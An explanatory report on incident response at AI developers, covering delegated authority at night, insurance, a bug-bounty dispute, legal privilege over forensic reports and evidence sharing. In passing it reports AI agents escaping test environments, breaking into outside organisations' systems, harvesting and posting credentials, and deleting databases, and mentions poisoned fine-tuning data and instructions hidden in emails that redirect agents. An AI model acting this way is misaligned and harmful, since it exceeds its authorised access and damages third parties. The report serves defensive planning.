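Deputies matter more than they seem to, because all five permissions are needed. Suppose five different people each hold one permission, and each has a 75% chance of answering a call at night. The chance that all five answer is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. If each has one deputy who is just as likely to answer, the chance of getting all five permissions rises to 72%, and with two deputies each it rises to 92%. These figures assume that people miss calls independently of one another, but a public holiday or a company retreat can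 make many of them unavailable at once, so at least one deputy should live in another time zone or work a different rota.

A retainer settles much of the spending approval and paperwork in advance, but some retainers still require a signed statement of work for each incident, and a company may need that signature at night. NIST advises that a contract state who may act on the company's behalf. The security firm also needs a list of the company's employees whose calls it should accept.

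Microsoft argues that escalating unnecessarily does little harm, while escalating late can do a great deal. That is true of waking a colleague or consulting a firm for an hour, but less true of giving outsiders access to the systems that hold a model's weights. An attacker who knows about the delegation could pose as the security chief and request an account for a fictitious specialist. A company can reduce the danger by calling the requester back on a number it already has, limiting access granted under the delegation to copies of logs, and requiring two people to approve anything that touches the weights. The delegated authority should also lapse after two or three days unless the chief executive renews it.

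Companies can test these arrangements cheaply. Bruder and colleagues suggest exercises based on realistic scenarios, and note that companies may use them as much to decide how to handle a new problem as to practise. The most informative exercise for delegated authority is probably to telephone everyone on the list at 2 a.m. and record who answers.

### A suspected theft of weights at 2 a.m. on a Saturday

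In a hypothetical case, a developer's model takes up one terabyte. At 1:30 a.m. on a Saturday, an unfamiliar account starts copying the weights to an outside address at 50 megabytes a second. At that speed, copying the whole file will take five hours and 33 minutes. The company keeps its network records for only 24 hours.

| Time | With delegated authority | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sat 2:00 | An alert reaches the on-call engineer, who pages the incident commander | The same alert arrives, but only the security chief may declare an incident, and the security chief is asleep |
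| 2:20 | The commander declares an incident and has the connection cut; 150 gigabytes have left | The engineer leaves a third message; cutting the connection would interrupt paying customers |
| 3:00 | The commander calls the firm on retainer; a deputy general counsel approves the scope by telephone | 270 gigabytes have left |
| 4:00 | A deputy security chief opens read-only access, and the firm copies the network records | 450 gigabytes have left |
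| 5:00 | The company notifies its insurer and its cloud host | 630 gigabytes have left |
| 7:03 | The firm is tracing what else the account did on Friday | The last of the file leaves |
| 8:00 | The chief executive reads a summary and confirms the decisions | The security chief, awake since 7:30, declares an incident and starts telephoning firms |
| Noon | The firm reports no earlier copying in the records it saved | A firm sends its contract; the general counsel objects to the liability clause |
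| Sun noon | The investigation is in its second day | The contract is signed and the firm starts; every record from before Saturday noon has expired |

In the left-hand column the thief gets 15% of the file, which nobody could normally run as a working model. The thief gets the whole file in the right-hand column, and the records that would show where it went have expired.

The outside firm accounts for little of the difference. The company kept most of the file because somebody had the authority to declare an incident and cut a connection at 2:20. An employee could also have saved the network records if anyone had told the staff to. So a company that can agree on only one delegation should give its on-call staff the power to stop an activity and preserve the evidence. Delegating the authority to hire helps later, by letting the firm begin work on Saturday morning instead of Sunday afternoon.

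The engineer's hesitation in the right-hand column is realistic. Bruder and colleagues warn that a company may struggle to contain an attack without disabling something the business needs. An employee who may lose their job for interrupting service to customers will wait for someone more senior, whatever the monitoring shows. The delegation should therefore state that nobody will be penalised for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

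Weekends are a practical problem for real companies too. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends. The last came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company is based. OpenAI has not published who was on duty or whom they had to reach, so the hour may have had nothing to do with the slow shutdown that followed.

### Permissions the company cannot give itself

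Some permissions belong to other organisations, and no internal delegation can replace them.

Cyber insurance policies commonly pay for an incident response firm only if the insurer has agreed to the expense beforehand, and many insurers keep a list of approved firms. The company can still hire anyone, but it may have to pay the bill itself. For an AI developer, a list drawn up for ordinary break-ins may include nobody who can examine a model's weights. The developer can most easily get a machine-learning specialist added at renewal, when the insurer wants its business. It can also negotiate a clause that lets it spend up to a fixed sum in the first two or three days without prior consent.

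Insurers have recently been rewriting policies to deal with AI, with much of the change outside cyber insurance. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued optional endorsements for general liability policies, effective from January 2026, that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional services. A company with such exclusions could still have cover for incident response under its cyber policy. Some cyber insurers have explicitly included AI in their policies. In 2024, for example, Coalition added wording that treats a security failure caused by AI as a covered event.

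How a policy defines a covered event may matter more than any AI exclusion. Policies often cover "unauthorised access" or a "security failure". If an agent deletes a database using credentials its owner gave it, the deletion may not count as either, and most of the harmful agent incidents in the collection described earlier involved no attacker. A company should ask its insurer in writing, before an incident, whether its policy covers such a case.

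Customers and partners may also need to agree, because an agent's transcripts can contain their documents and messages. Contracts often forbid a company from showing such material to third parties. European Union data protection law also requires a company that processes personal data on a customer's behalf to get the customer's written authorisation before engaging another processor. The authorisation can be general, so a company can name its incident response firm in the contract in advance and avoid asking hundreds of customers during a crisis. Otherwise, the specialist can start with records that contain no customer data.

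A customer can give a specialist access to its own account, but only the cloud host or model supplier can let the specialist inspect the host's hardware or the supplier's weights. Bruder and colleagues list a company's reliance on third parties to operate its AI tools as one obstacle to an investigation. In July OpenAI's agents took over a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company, and Modal confirmed that its platform was not compromised. OpenAI also worked with JFrog, the developer of Artifactory, to reproduce the flaws and check the patches. Both companies cooperated, but a customer with less influence than OpenAI should ask for a contractual right to such cooperation.

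### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

A dispute in October 2026 showed how permission can fail when a company's systems include other companies' software. Cathedral, a security start-up, used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's business systems. It was acting under Anthropic's bug bounty, a standing offer to reward researchers who find and report security flaws, and had not been called in to deal with an incident.

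Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, summarises a draft of Cathedral's report that the Washington Post had reviewed. Cathedral wrote that its agents found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in less than 12 hours by exploiting flaws in third-party business software. It maintains that it accessed only the bare minimum of data, in line with good practice in security research. A fuller account from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), reports that Cathedral says it submitted the findings through the bounty programme earlier in October and notified the software suppliers.

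Anthropic confirms part of this. It says the researchers spent several days failing to break into its own software, then reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and basic user account records. It says they did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. Anthropic also says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It disabled the software until the suppliers confirmed a fix, and told federal officials. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking the bounty's rules and not disclosing everything it had done.

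Anthropic has a reasonable case under the rules, though the public evidence cannot settle it. Under the version Anthropic posted in May 2026, researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. They must not read communications or other data stored on Anthropic's systems, except inadvertently, and they must report any such access. Slack messages about advanced models are communications in the ordinary sense. But neither side has published how many messages Cathedral's agents opened, or whether they could have proved the flaw without opening any.

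Cathedral may also have needed permission from the third-party software's suppliers before it tested their products, and telling them afterwards is no substitute. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes systems that a third party owns, operates or controls, even when they sit under an Anthropic web domain. The bounty's promise not to sue can cover only legal action by Anthropic. *Safe Harbor*, guidance from HackerOne, which hosts the bounty, adds that adopting such a promise does not widen a programme's scope.

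Anthropic also reserved the right to decide, in its "sole determination", whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This suits the company but not others, because it would be judging people who had embarrassed it. Cathedral is not impartial either, since it sells security tools to the government and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's own dispute with Anthropic.

A good argument in Cathedral's favour is that a company writing the scope will tend to leave out systems it has forgotten about, while attackers are not limited by the scope. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation and concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. Cathedral's first few days suggest that a properly authorised test confined to Anthropic's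 own software might have found nothing.

None of this justifies improvising during an incident. Anthropic had to handle the activity as an intrusion until it knew who was responsible, and responders who are already chasing one intruder should not also have to investigate a second set of unexplained logins. A specialist who starts work after only a phone call could end up in the same argument, with no agreed record of what the company allowed. Even a three-line email naming the systems, hours and accounts would prevent most of these problems, provided the company also gets consent from any supplier whose systems are listed.

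### OpenAI's published arrangements

OpenAI says that during its July response, teams from across the company reported regularly to executive leadership. Outside lawyers worked with experts "retained to assist counsel", including CrowdStrike, so the specialists' work ran at least partly through the lawyers. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, makes recommendations to the leadership and oversees the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Above them, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. OpenAI writes that the investigation and the repairs were reviewed through these established processes.

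The arrangement shows who advised and who oversaw, but it is less clear about who decided. In its account, OpenAI does not name the post responsible for letting the run of 27 June continue or for letting the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July.

OpenAI promised in August to "clarify decision rights" for misalignment incidents. Its examples are pausing or ending an activity, isolating systems, imposing containment measures, coordinating notices to affected parties, and approving restoration. These cover the most important decisions of June and July. The examples do not include hiring outside specialists or giving them access, though OpenAI does not present the list as complete.

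A reorganisation can leave it unclear who may authorise the call. In August the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whoever is right, a company that assigns this power to a team should check after every reorganisation that someone still holds it.

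The leadership has shown that it can stop work on a large scale. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI announced it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, while it strengthened safeguards and rewrote its safety rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposed that staff should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier. Staff would then need a documented reason to continue, whereas in June a run went on because nobody judged that it had to stop.

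*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI posted on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release, and covers incident response and disclosure. The automatic stop that 日本時事新聞 reported, for models in training that reach the internet, needs no human decision. In other cases someone has to give the order, and even a very fast halt is of limited use if it takes hours to find a person authorised to order it.

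### Should managers choose the reviewer of their own decisions?

Managers have a reasonable claim to choose the outside firm. They know the systems, can judge which firms have the skills, and are available at once, while a board committee may need days to meet. Directors who pick a firm without technical advice may pick badly. Managers are also responsible for the response, so it would be odd to deny them the choice of who helps. A well-known firm has its own reputation to protect, which limits how far it will compromise its work to please a client.

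The case against letting managers commission reviews of their own decisions is that they can influence a review without asking anyone to lie. It may be enough to choose a firm that hopes for more work, or to set a scope that begins the day after the decision in question. A review of OpenAI's response that started on 19 July could be accurate in every detail and still leave out the decision of 27 June. Commercial pressure adds to the temptation. Bruder and colleagues warn that incentives for rapid innovation can work against the priorities of incident response, and the managers who feel those incentives most may be the ones under review.

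Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different jobs. Managers should choose the firm that contains the damage, because speed matters most and the firm's first questions are about the intruder. They should not choose who reviews their own decisions or what period the review covers. A board committee can make those choices a week or two later with little harm, provided that the managers have preserved the records and nobody has already asked the emergency firm to assess its own client.

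A committee is only a partial answer, since its members may have approved the strategy that led to the incident. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Paul Christiano (2026), an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September, wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, a committee that chooses a reviewer should also publish who made the choice, which dates and decisions the review covered, and whether the managers could change the report. A small company without such a committee could let the organisation it harmed approve the reviewer, which would be slower but harder to dismiss as self-serving.

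## Contracts, legal privilege and later demands for the findings

After finding someone to authorise the call, a company still has to agree terms with the specialist, often within hours. The contract determines what the specialist examines and who receives the findings. It can also affect whether the company must later hand those findings to people who sue it. Judges deciding this have looked at details as small as which department paid the bill.

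### What the contract has to settle

A company can negotiate most terms in advance through a retainer, leaving only the questions for the incident itself. The times in this table are illustrative.

| Term | What the parties might agree |
|---|---|
| Client | The company, for containment and repair; its outside lawyers, for work that supports legal advice |
| Questions | How the intruder or agent got access, what it reached and whether anyone altered the model, from the earliest known sign onwards |
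| Deliverables | A spoken briefing every day, a list of affected systems after three days and a written timeline after 30 |
| Response time | A named investigator on the telephone within one hour and examining evidence within four |
| Confidentiality | No disclosure without written consent; if a court or agency demands material from the firm, the firm tells the company first where the law allows |
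| Ownership and deletion | The company owns the findings and all copies of its data; the firm deletes its copies after 90 days unless the company's lawyers tell it to keep them |
| Subcontractors and AI tools | Only those on an agreed list, under the same confidentiality terms |
| Liability | A cap of several times the fee, and a higher one for leaks |
| Publication | The company may publish the facts; the firm may publicly correct a misstatement of its findings |

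The questions set for outside specialists need especially careful wording when an incident involves a model. A retainer written for ordinary break-ins may define the job as investigating "unauthorised access", in which case the firm has not agreed to examine the model. A developer can add a machine-learning specialist to the contract as an approved subcontractor, so that it covers both kinds of work.

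Deletion clauses can conflict with a legal duty to keep evidence. In a letter of 4 August 2026, State attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data, starting with everything "relating in any way" to the Hugging Face intrusion. A specialist whose contract required deletion within 14 days might already have destroyed some of it. A company's lawyers therefore need to be able to suspend deletion with a single message that also binds subcontractors.

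AI tools raise a similar problem, because an investigator who pastes transcripts into a hosted model gives a copy to the model's supplier, which may be a competitor of the client. The contract should list the permitted tools, where they run, and whether their suppliers may keep the data or train on it. Banning these tools entirely would be impractical when an incident produces many thousands of events. The firm should also check beforehand that its tools will work on attack material. The leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee noted in a letter to OpenAI that safeguards against misuse can also stop defenders from using models for forensics (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

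Forensic firms often try to limit their liability to the fees they receive. Under such a cap, the client in the earlier example could recover at most $80,000 of the $2 million that a leak might cost. No forensic firm could plausibly insure itself against the loss of a frontier model's weights. A developer will usually gain more by restricting what the firm may copy than by arguing over the cap.

The company's contracts with its suppliers may also require notice of an incident. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the live internet during security tests in an environment run by Irregular, and had got into three organisations' systems. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April, and at least some of the affected organisations knew nothing until Anthropic told them, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The firm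 advises companies to check whether their agreements with model providers, evaluation vendors and sandbox platforms require notice of incidents that spread from the supplier to the customer.

### Why lawyers often do the hiring

Companies often have forensic firms work for their outside lawyers, as CrowdStrike did for OpenAI's, because American law offers two protections for work connected with legal advice or lawsuits. A forensic firm working directly for the security department may get neither.

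Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Forensic engineers are not lawyers, but in *United States v. Kovel* (1961) a federal appeals court in New York extended the privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs, much as an interpreter would. The court said the privilege does not apply if the client wants the accountant's own advice. By analogy, a security firm has a good claim to privilege when it explains server logs so that a lawyer can assess liability, but a poor one when it tells engineers how to repair the servers. When a document serves both purposes, as many do, the federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, asks which purpose was primary.

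The work-product doctrine protects documents that a party or its representative prepares in anticipation of litigation. Most federal courts ask whether the document exists "because of" the litigation, and many also ask whether the company would have produced it in substantially similar form anyway. That test is hard to meet after a break-in, because almost any company would investigate one even if nobody could sue. Even when the doctrine applies, an opponent can obtain the factual parts by showing that it substantially needs them and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship, though courts guard lawyers' opinions more closely.

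A company usually loses attorney-client privilege over legal advice if it shows that advice to an outsider. Work-product protection generally survives sharing, unless the company gives the document to an opponent or makes it much easier for one to obtain. Most federal appeals courts also refuse to let a company waive privilege for a regulator while keeping it against everyone else.

### Reports that companies had to hand over

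In July 2019 the bank Capital One discovered that an intruder had taken data on about 100 million people in the United States. The bank already had a contract with the forensic firm Mandiant and had paid in advance for a block of incident response hours. Capital One then hired outside lawyers, who signed a letter with the bank and Mandiant. The letter was for the same services on the same terms as the existing contract, except that Mandiant would take direction from the lawyers.

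In May 2020 a magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing the bank, and a district judge upheld the order the next month. Although lawsuits were clearly coming, Capital One had not shown that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report without them. The bank had first paid for the work from a retainer it classed as a "business critical" expense, then from its cybersecurity budget, and only later moved the cost to its legal department. About 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm received the report.

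The law firm Clark Hill argued that it had run two investigations after hackers broke into its systems in 2017. It said that eSentire, its usual security supplier, had investigated for business purposes, while Duff & Phelps, hired by outside lawyers, had helped with legal advice. In *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill* (2021), a federal judge in Washington, D.C. rejected this account. The evidence suggested that Duff & Phelps had replaced eSentire, which had produced no comparable findings. Clark Hill had shared the Duff & Phelps report with its IT staff and the FBI, and the report included pages of advice on improving security. Clark Hill had also stated in the lawsuit that its understanding of the attack came solely from its lawyers and their consultants, which left no other document that could have served the ordinary business purpose.

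When Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores in Pennsylvania, received security alerts in 2019, it immediately hired outside lawyers, who then hired the forensic firm Kroll, as many lawyers recommend. But the contract undermined Rutter's claim that Kroll's report was privileged, because it described Kroll's purpose as finding out whether unauthorised activity had compromised sensitive data, and how far. A Rutter's executive then testified that he had not been contemplating lawsuits at the time and that Kroll would have done the work regardless. In July 2021 a magistrate judge ordered Rutter's to produce the report, reasoning that a company that does not yet know whether it has been breached can hardly be investigating because it expects a lawsuit over a breach.

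### Reports that judges protected

The retailer Target ran two investigations after thieves stole customers' payment card details in 2013. One Verizon team investigated on behalf of several card companies. Another worked for Target's lawyers, and the two teams did not share their work. In 2015 a magistrate judge in Minnesota let Target withhold most of the lawyers' material, partly because the customers could learn how the breach had happened through the ordinary investigation for the card companies. But the judge ordered Target to produce its chief executive's emails updating the board, because those emails neither sought nor gave legal advice.

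Experian, a credit reporting company, kept its report private with only one investigation by an outside firm. Its lawyers hired Mandiant after a breach in 2015, and the customers who sued argued that Experian had to investigate anyway. In 2017 a federal judge in California refused to order the report's release because Experian's own incident response team had not received the full report, which it would have needed if the report had been meant to guide repairs. Mandiant had also worked from copies of the servers, so the customers' experts could examine the same copies.

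Experian's victory is hard to reconcile fully with Clark Hill's defeat. Both companies relied on one main outside report, and a stricter judge might have asked Experian what else it would have used to understand the breach. All of these rulings came from trial-level judges, so none binds a judge in another case. A company planning now should assume that a court will take the stricter approach of 2020 and 2021.

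In October 2025 the federal court of appeals for Ohio and three other states blocked an order for the energy company FirstEnergy to hand over records of internal investigations into a bribery scandal. The court held that a company that seeks legal advice keeps the privilege even if it also uses the advice for business decisions, which weakens an argument plaintiffs often make. But law firms had conducted the FirstEnergy investigations, so the ruling helps companies less when the main document is an engineer's account of a server.

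In February 2026, a federal judge in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered documents that a criminal defendant had prepared with Claude and then sent to his lawyers. The defendant had acted on his own initiative, and the supplier's terms did not promise confidentiality. The judge left open whether the result would differ if a lawyer had directed the work. A forensic firm working for lawyers should therefore get their written instruction to use a particular AI tool, and use it on an account whose terms keep the data confidential.

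### Australia's stricter test

To decide whether a document is privileged, Australian courts ask whether its dominant purpose was legal advice or litigation. It is not enough for this to have been one of several purposes, even an important one.

The telecommunications company Optus failed this test after a breach in 2022 that exposed millions of customers' data. It announced that the accounting firm Deloitte would review the attack to help Optus understand it and prevent another, and that the findings might help other organisations. The announcement did not mention legal advice. Optus later argued that Deloitte's main job had been to help Optus's lawyers. A Federal Court judge rejected the claim in 2023, finding that management also wanted to know the causes and review its handling of cyber risk. The Full Court left that decision in place in May 2024.

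In March 2025 another Federal Court judge reached a similar conclusion about the health insurer Medibank, whose 2022 breach affected about 9.7 million people. Medibank had to produce three Deloitte reports. It had told the public and investors about Deloitte's review, and the financial regulator had taken a close interest in it. Medibank kept privilege over some documents from other technical specialists who worked on the same incident. These documents served its lawyers more directly.

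Both companies had good reason to announce a review, since customers wanted to know that someone was looking for the cause. But a company that reassures the public by promising an inquiry will struggle to persuade a judge later that the inquiry was mainly for its lawyers.

### Separating repair from legal advice

The rulings suggest running two investigations from the start. A repair team finds the cause, restores the systems and writes a factual report, assuming that opponents will read it. A legal team helps the lawyers judge who might sue, whether the company took reasonable care and what a settlement might cost. The legal team needs its own contract describing that work, and the legal department should pay for the work from the beginning. Only people who need the legal advice should receive the legal team's report. One firm can supply both teams, as Verizon did for Target, provided they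 work separately.

The same report can be protected or exposed depending on these arrangements. Suppose someone poisons the fine-tuning data of a lender's loan-assessment model, which then wrongly rejects 3,000 applicants. In both versions below, a forensic firm writes the same 40-page report, which traces the poisoned examples to a contractor's stolen password and concludes that a data check the lender had postponed would have caught them.

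| Fact | Report probably exposed | Report probably protected |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The lawyers sign a letter that repeats the existing retainer | The lawyers sign a new contract for help in assessing the applicants' claims |
| Budget | Security | Legal |
| Other investigation | None | A repair team writes its own report on the cause |
| Readers | 45 people, including the engineers who rebuild the model | The outside lawyers, the general counsel and two directors |
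| Use | Engineers work through its findings | Lawyers use it to decide whether to settle |

In the exposed version, the applicants' lawyers can read the firm's conclusion about the postponed check aloud in court. In the protected version, the lender can keep that damaging expert opinion out of court, but it can't hide the postponement. The lawyers can still question its staff under oath about whether anyone postponed a check, obtain the repair team's report, and ask for the training data.

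A second investigation is expensive, and many companies will not need one. Suppose the legal team costs $150,000, there is a 10% chance of a lawsuit, and there is a 60% chance that a judge would then uphold the protection. The company has only a 6% chance of benefiting, so the protection would have to save it $2.5 million in a lawsuit to be worth buying ($150,000 / 0.06). A small firm whose agent deleted its own test data needs only a good repair. A developer whose model broke into other companies is much more likely to be sued, and the claims would be much larger.

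OpenAI's public descriptions of CrowdStrike's role partly support and partly weaken a claim of privilege. In its technical report, OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as "retained to assist counsel", which fits the legal tests well. But it also writes there that it engaged CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings and to help identify updates to its technology, policies and procedures. An opponent would call that an ordinary business purpose and cite Clark Hill. If CrowdStrike did the two jobs under separate contracts, OpenAI could answer with that fact. OpenAI has not published the contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how strong its claim would be.

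### What secrecy costs

Measures that strengthen a privilege claim can make the investigation less useful. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the security researchers Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed dozens of people who work on breaches. They found that lawyers often discourage forensic firms from writing down recommendations, and sometimes from writing a final report. The engineers who have to prevent the next breach may then receive only a spoken summary, and insurers and other companies learn even less.

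Sharing findings narrowly is especially risky in AI incidents, because the person who recognises an odd behaviour may work in a different department from the investigators, as happened with OpenAI's message board. If lawyers restrict the findings to five people, that person may not see them. Customers and other developers also miss a warning about flaws that may exist in their own systems.

Legal privilege covers communications, not facts. The US Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), which established that clients cannot conceal a fact merely by telling it to their lawyers. A company can therefore keep its lawyers' assessment private and still publish what happened. OpenAI published a timeline of its incident, much of it to the minute, even though its outside experts were assisting its lawyers.

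The safest basis for a public account is the repair team's records. If a company quotes or summarises the legal team's report, opponents may argue that it has waived protection for the rest. This is another reason to pay for a proper repair report, since without one the company may have nothing it can safely publish.

The reply is right about the law but only partly answers the objection. A list of events leaves out why staff let a test continue and whether a competent team should have stopped it. Other companies could often learn most from those judgements. The company also chooses which facts to publish, and outsiders who suspect it has left out the awkward ones will ask for the underlying records.

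### Who demanded the findings in 2026

OpenAI received several such demands within six weeks of its July disclosure. On 31 July the House subcommittee leaders, a Republican and a Democrat, asked for a briefing. The state attorneys general later asked the company to preserve evidence. They wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, which gave the company a clear reason to expect litigation from then on.

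Alabama's subpoena went further, because a court can enforce it. It demands all potentially relevant documents, data and information, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The announcement of 24 August cites the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws as the legal basis. A company can normally withhold privileged documents from such a subpoena, but it must be ready to justify the claim of privilege to a judge. It is unclear what OpenAI has handed over.

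Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House, asked OpenAI for logs and answers on 10 August. OpenAI replied on 31 August, pointing to its conference presentation, its blog post and technical reports, and the assessment by METR and Redwood Research. Casar (2026) wrote back on 2 September, calling the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs. He listed questions that OpenAI had not answered, including how it had classified the models under its own risk policy, whether it had told law enforcement, and what had happened to the credentials and data the agents took. He asked for full responses by 15 September.

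A week later, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked in a letter whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information they requested, and when it had told its Safety and Security Committee about the breaches (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He set a deadline of 24 September. Blumenthal and Casar, both Democrats, describe the reviewers' limits differently. Blumenthal, relying on press reports, wrote that OpenAI had allowed access to only one week of data. Casar wrote that the reviewers had six days of supervised access to data from 26 June to 13 July. One or both may have confused the time spent reading with the dates of the records, and a published scope would have made the difference clear.

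Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation in the same week. Mills reported that Hawley sent 16 questions, asked for a wide range of documents by 1 October and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report. In it, OpenAI identifies one affected service only as "Organization 1". CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* adds that Hawley wanted internal communications and thought the outside reviewers had too little visibility. A spokesperson answered that OpenAI had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report. It is unclear whether OpenAI met either senator's deadline.

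Letters from members of Congress are requests, and a company can refuse them, though refusing does some political damage. A committee can follow up with a subpoena. Congress has long maintained that it does not have to honour attorney-client privilege, although committees often do. Hiring a specialist through lawyers therefore protects the specialist's report better in court than in a congressional investigation.

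A British parliamentary committee sought findings withheld by redaction in November, in a case that did not involve a security incident. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic used its redaction right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full version. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the committee would also have accepted the missing material in another form and wanted the basis for each redaction.

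Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White gave this as a general reason for the redactions and did not go through them one by one. White did not claim legal privilege, and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

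Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He argued that reasons for not publishing material do not rule out showing it privately to a committee. That is a fair answer to White's reason, since a committee is not a competing developer. Anthropic could still worry about a leak, but it could reduce that risk by letting a few members or advisers read the report under supervision without keeping copies. Commons committees have the formal power to order people to produce documents, though the House has few practical ways to punish a refusal. A company and its reviewer could avoid this kind of dispute by agreeing in their contract which public bodies may read the unredacted report in confidence.

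## What evidence to hand over and how it can leak

Once a specialist has signed a contract, the company has to decide which evidence to hand over and in what form. Any file that might help the investigation might also leak. A sensible rule is to start with the question the specialist has to answer and share the least revealing material that can answer it, which is often less than people expect. For example, an investigator tracing a theft of weights mostly needs to know who opened the file and where it went, and can learn both without seeing the weights.

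### Eight kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What an investigator can learn | Harm if it leaks | Least revealing form that may be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | Whether someone altered the model; whether a file found elsewhere is a copy | Anyone can run the model without its safeguards, permanently | Fingerprints of the files |
| Training data | Whether someone planted examples | Exposes personal data, licensed works and the developer's methods | Searches run by the company, with counts and a few matching examples |
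| System prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model) | Whether someone changed the instructions | Exposes internal tools and the wording of safeguards | The lines that differ from the approved version |
| Transcripts and chains of thought | What the model did and the reasoning it wrote down | Rivals can train on them; they may hold secrets the model came across | A list of actions, then full transcripts of selected runs |
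| Customer conversations | Whether hidden instructions arrived in a customer's document; who was harmed | Breaches privacy and contracts | The relevant passages, with codes in place of names |
| Live credentials | What the intruder could reach | Gives immediate access to systems | Each credential's label, permissions and last use, without the secret itself |
| Unpatched vulnerabilities | How the intruder got in | Exposes everyone who uses the software | The product, version and dates; full details only for its maker and the people testing the fix |
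| Names of other victims | How far the incident spread | Embarrasses the victims and invites attacks before they have made repairs | Codes, with the names known to a few people |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint completely, so a match with a known good copy shows that nobody altered the file. A company can also split a one-terabyte model into 1,000 blocks and fingerprint each one, which locates any alteration to within a gigabyte. Fingerprints can't identify a stolen model that the thief has compressed or trained further, because most of the weights will have changed. The specialist then has to compare the weights directly or test whether the two models behave alike.

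Outside specialists can also search the training data instead of receiving a copy. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to run classifiers (here, models instructed to label each example) over training data, for instance to count how often similar incidents occurred during training. This gives the researchers a count without moving the data. Searching works less well for poisoned data because nobody knows in advance what the planted examples look like.

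Transcripts are harder to reduce because understanding why a model acted as it did usually requires its chain of thought, which developers guard closely. METR (2026) puts hidden chains of thought on the third level of its four-level scheme, together with the outputs of unreleased models. Only material such as model architectures, release dates and internal incidents ranks higher.

Transcripts can also contain other people's secrets. On 10 July one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the agents' message board. Anyone given an unedited copy of the board would have received the credentials too. But heavy editing can destroy evidence. If an agent followed instructions hidden in a customer's email, blanking out the email for privacy removes the evidence of what caused the incident. It is safer to replace names and account numbers and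 leave the rest of the text alone.

A credential that no longer works can still be useful evidence, as it was when OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their findings. Companies that trust each other less can compare fingerprints of credentials instead of the credentials themselves. This is safe for long random strings, which nobody can guess, but not for victims' names, because anyone can fingerprint a list of likely companies and look for matches.

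OpenAI told JFrog about the first Artifactory flaw on 6 July, a day after responders found the compromise. A software maker needs the full details of a flaw at once because only the maker can fix it for every user. Victims' names can usually be disclosed later, although a code such as OpenAI's "Organization 1" gives little protection if the surrounding details make the organisation easy to identify.

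### How evidence escapes

An outside firm is a target because it holds material from many clients. In December 2020 FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, disclosed that attackers had stolen its security testing tools and looked for information about some of its government customers. It said it had found no evidence that they had taken data from the main systems holding its incident response work.

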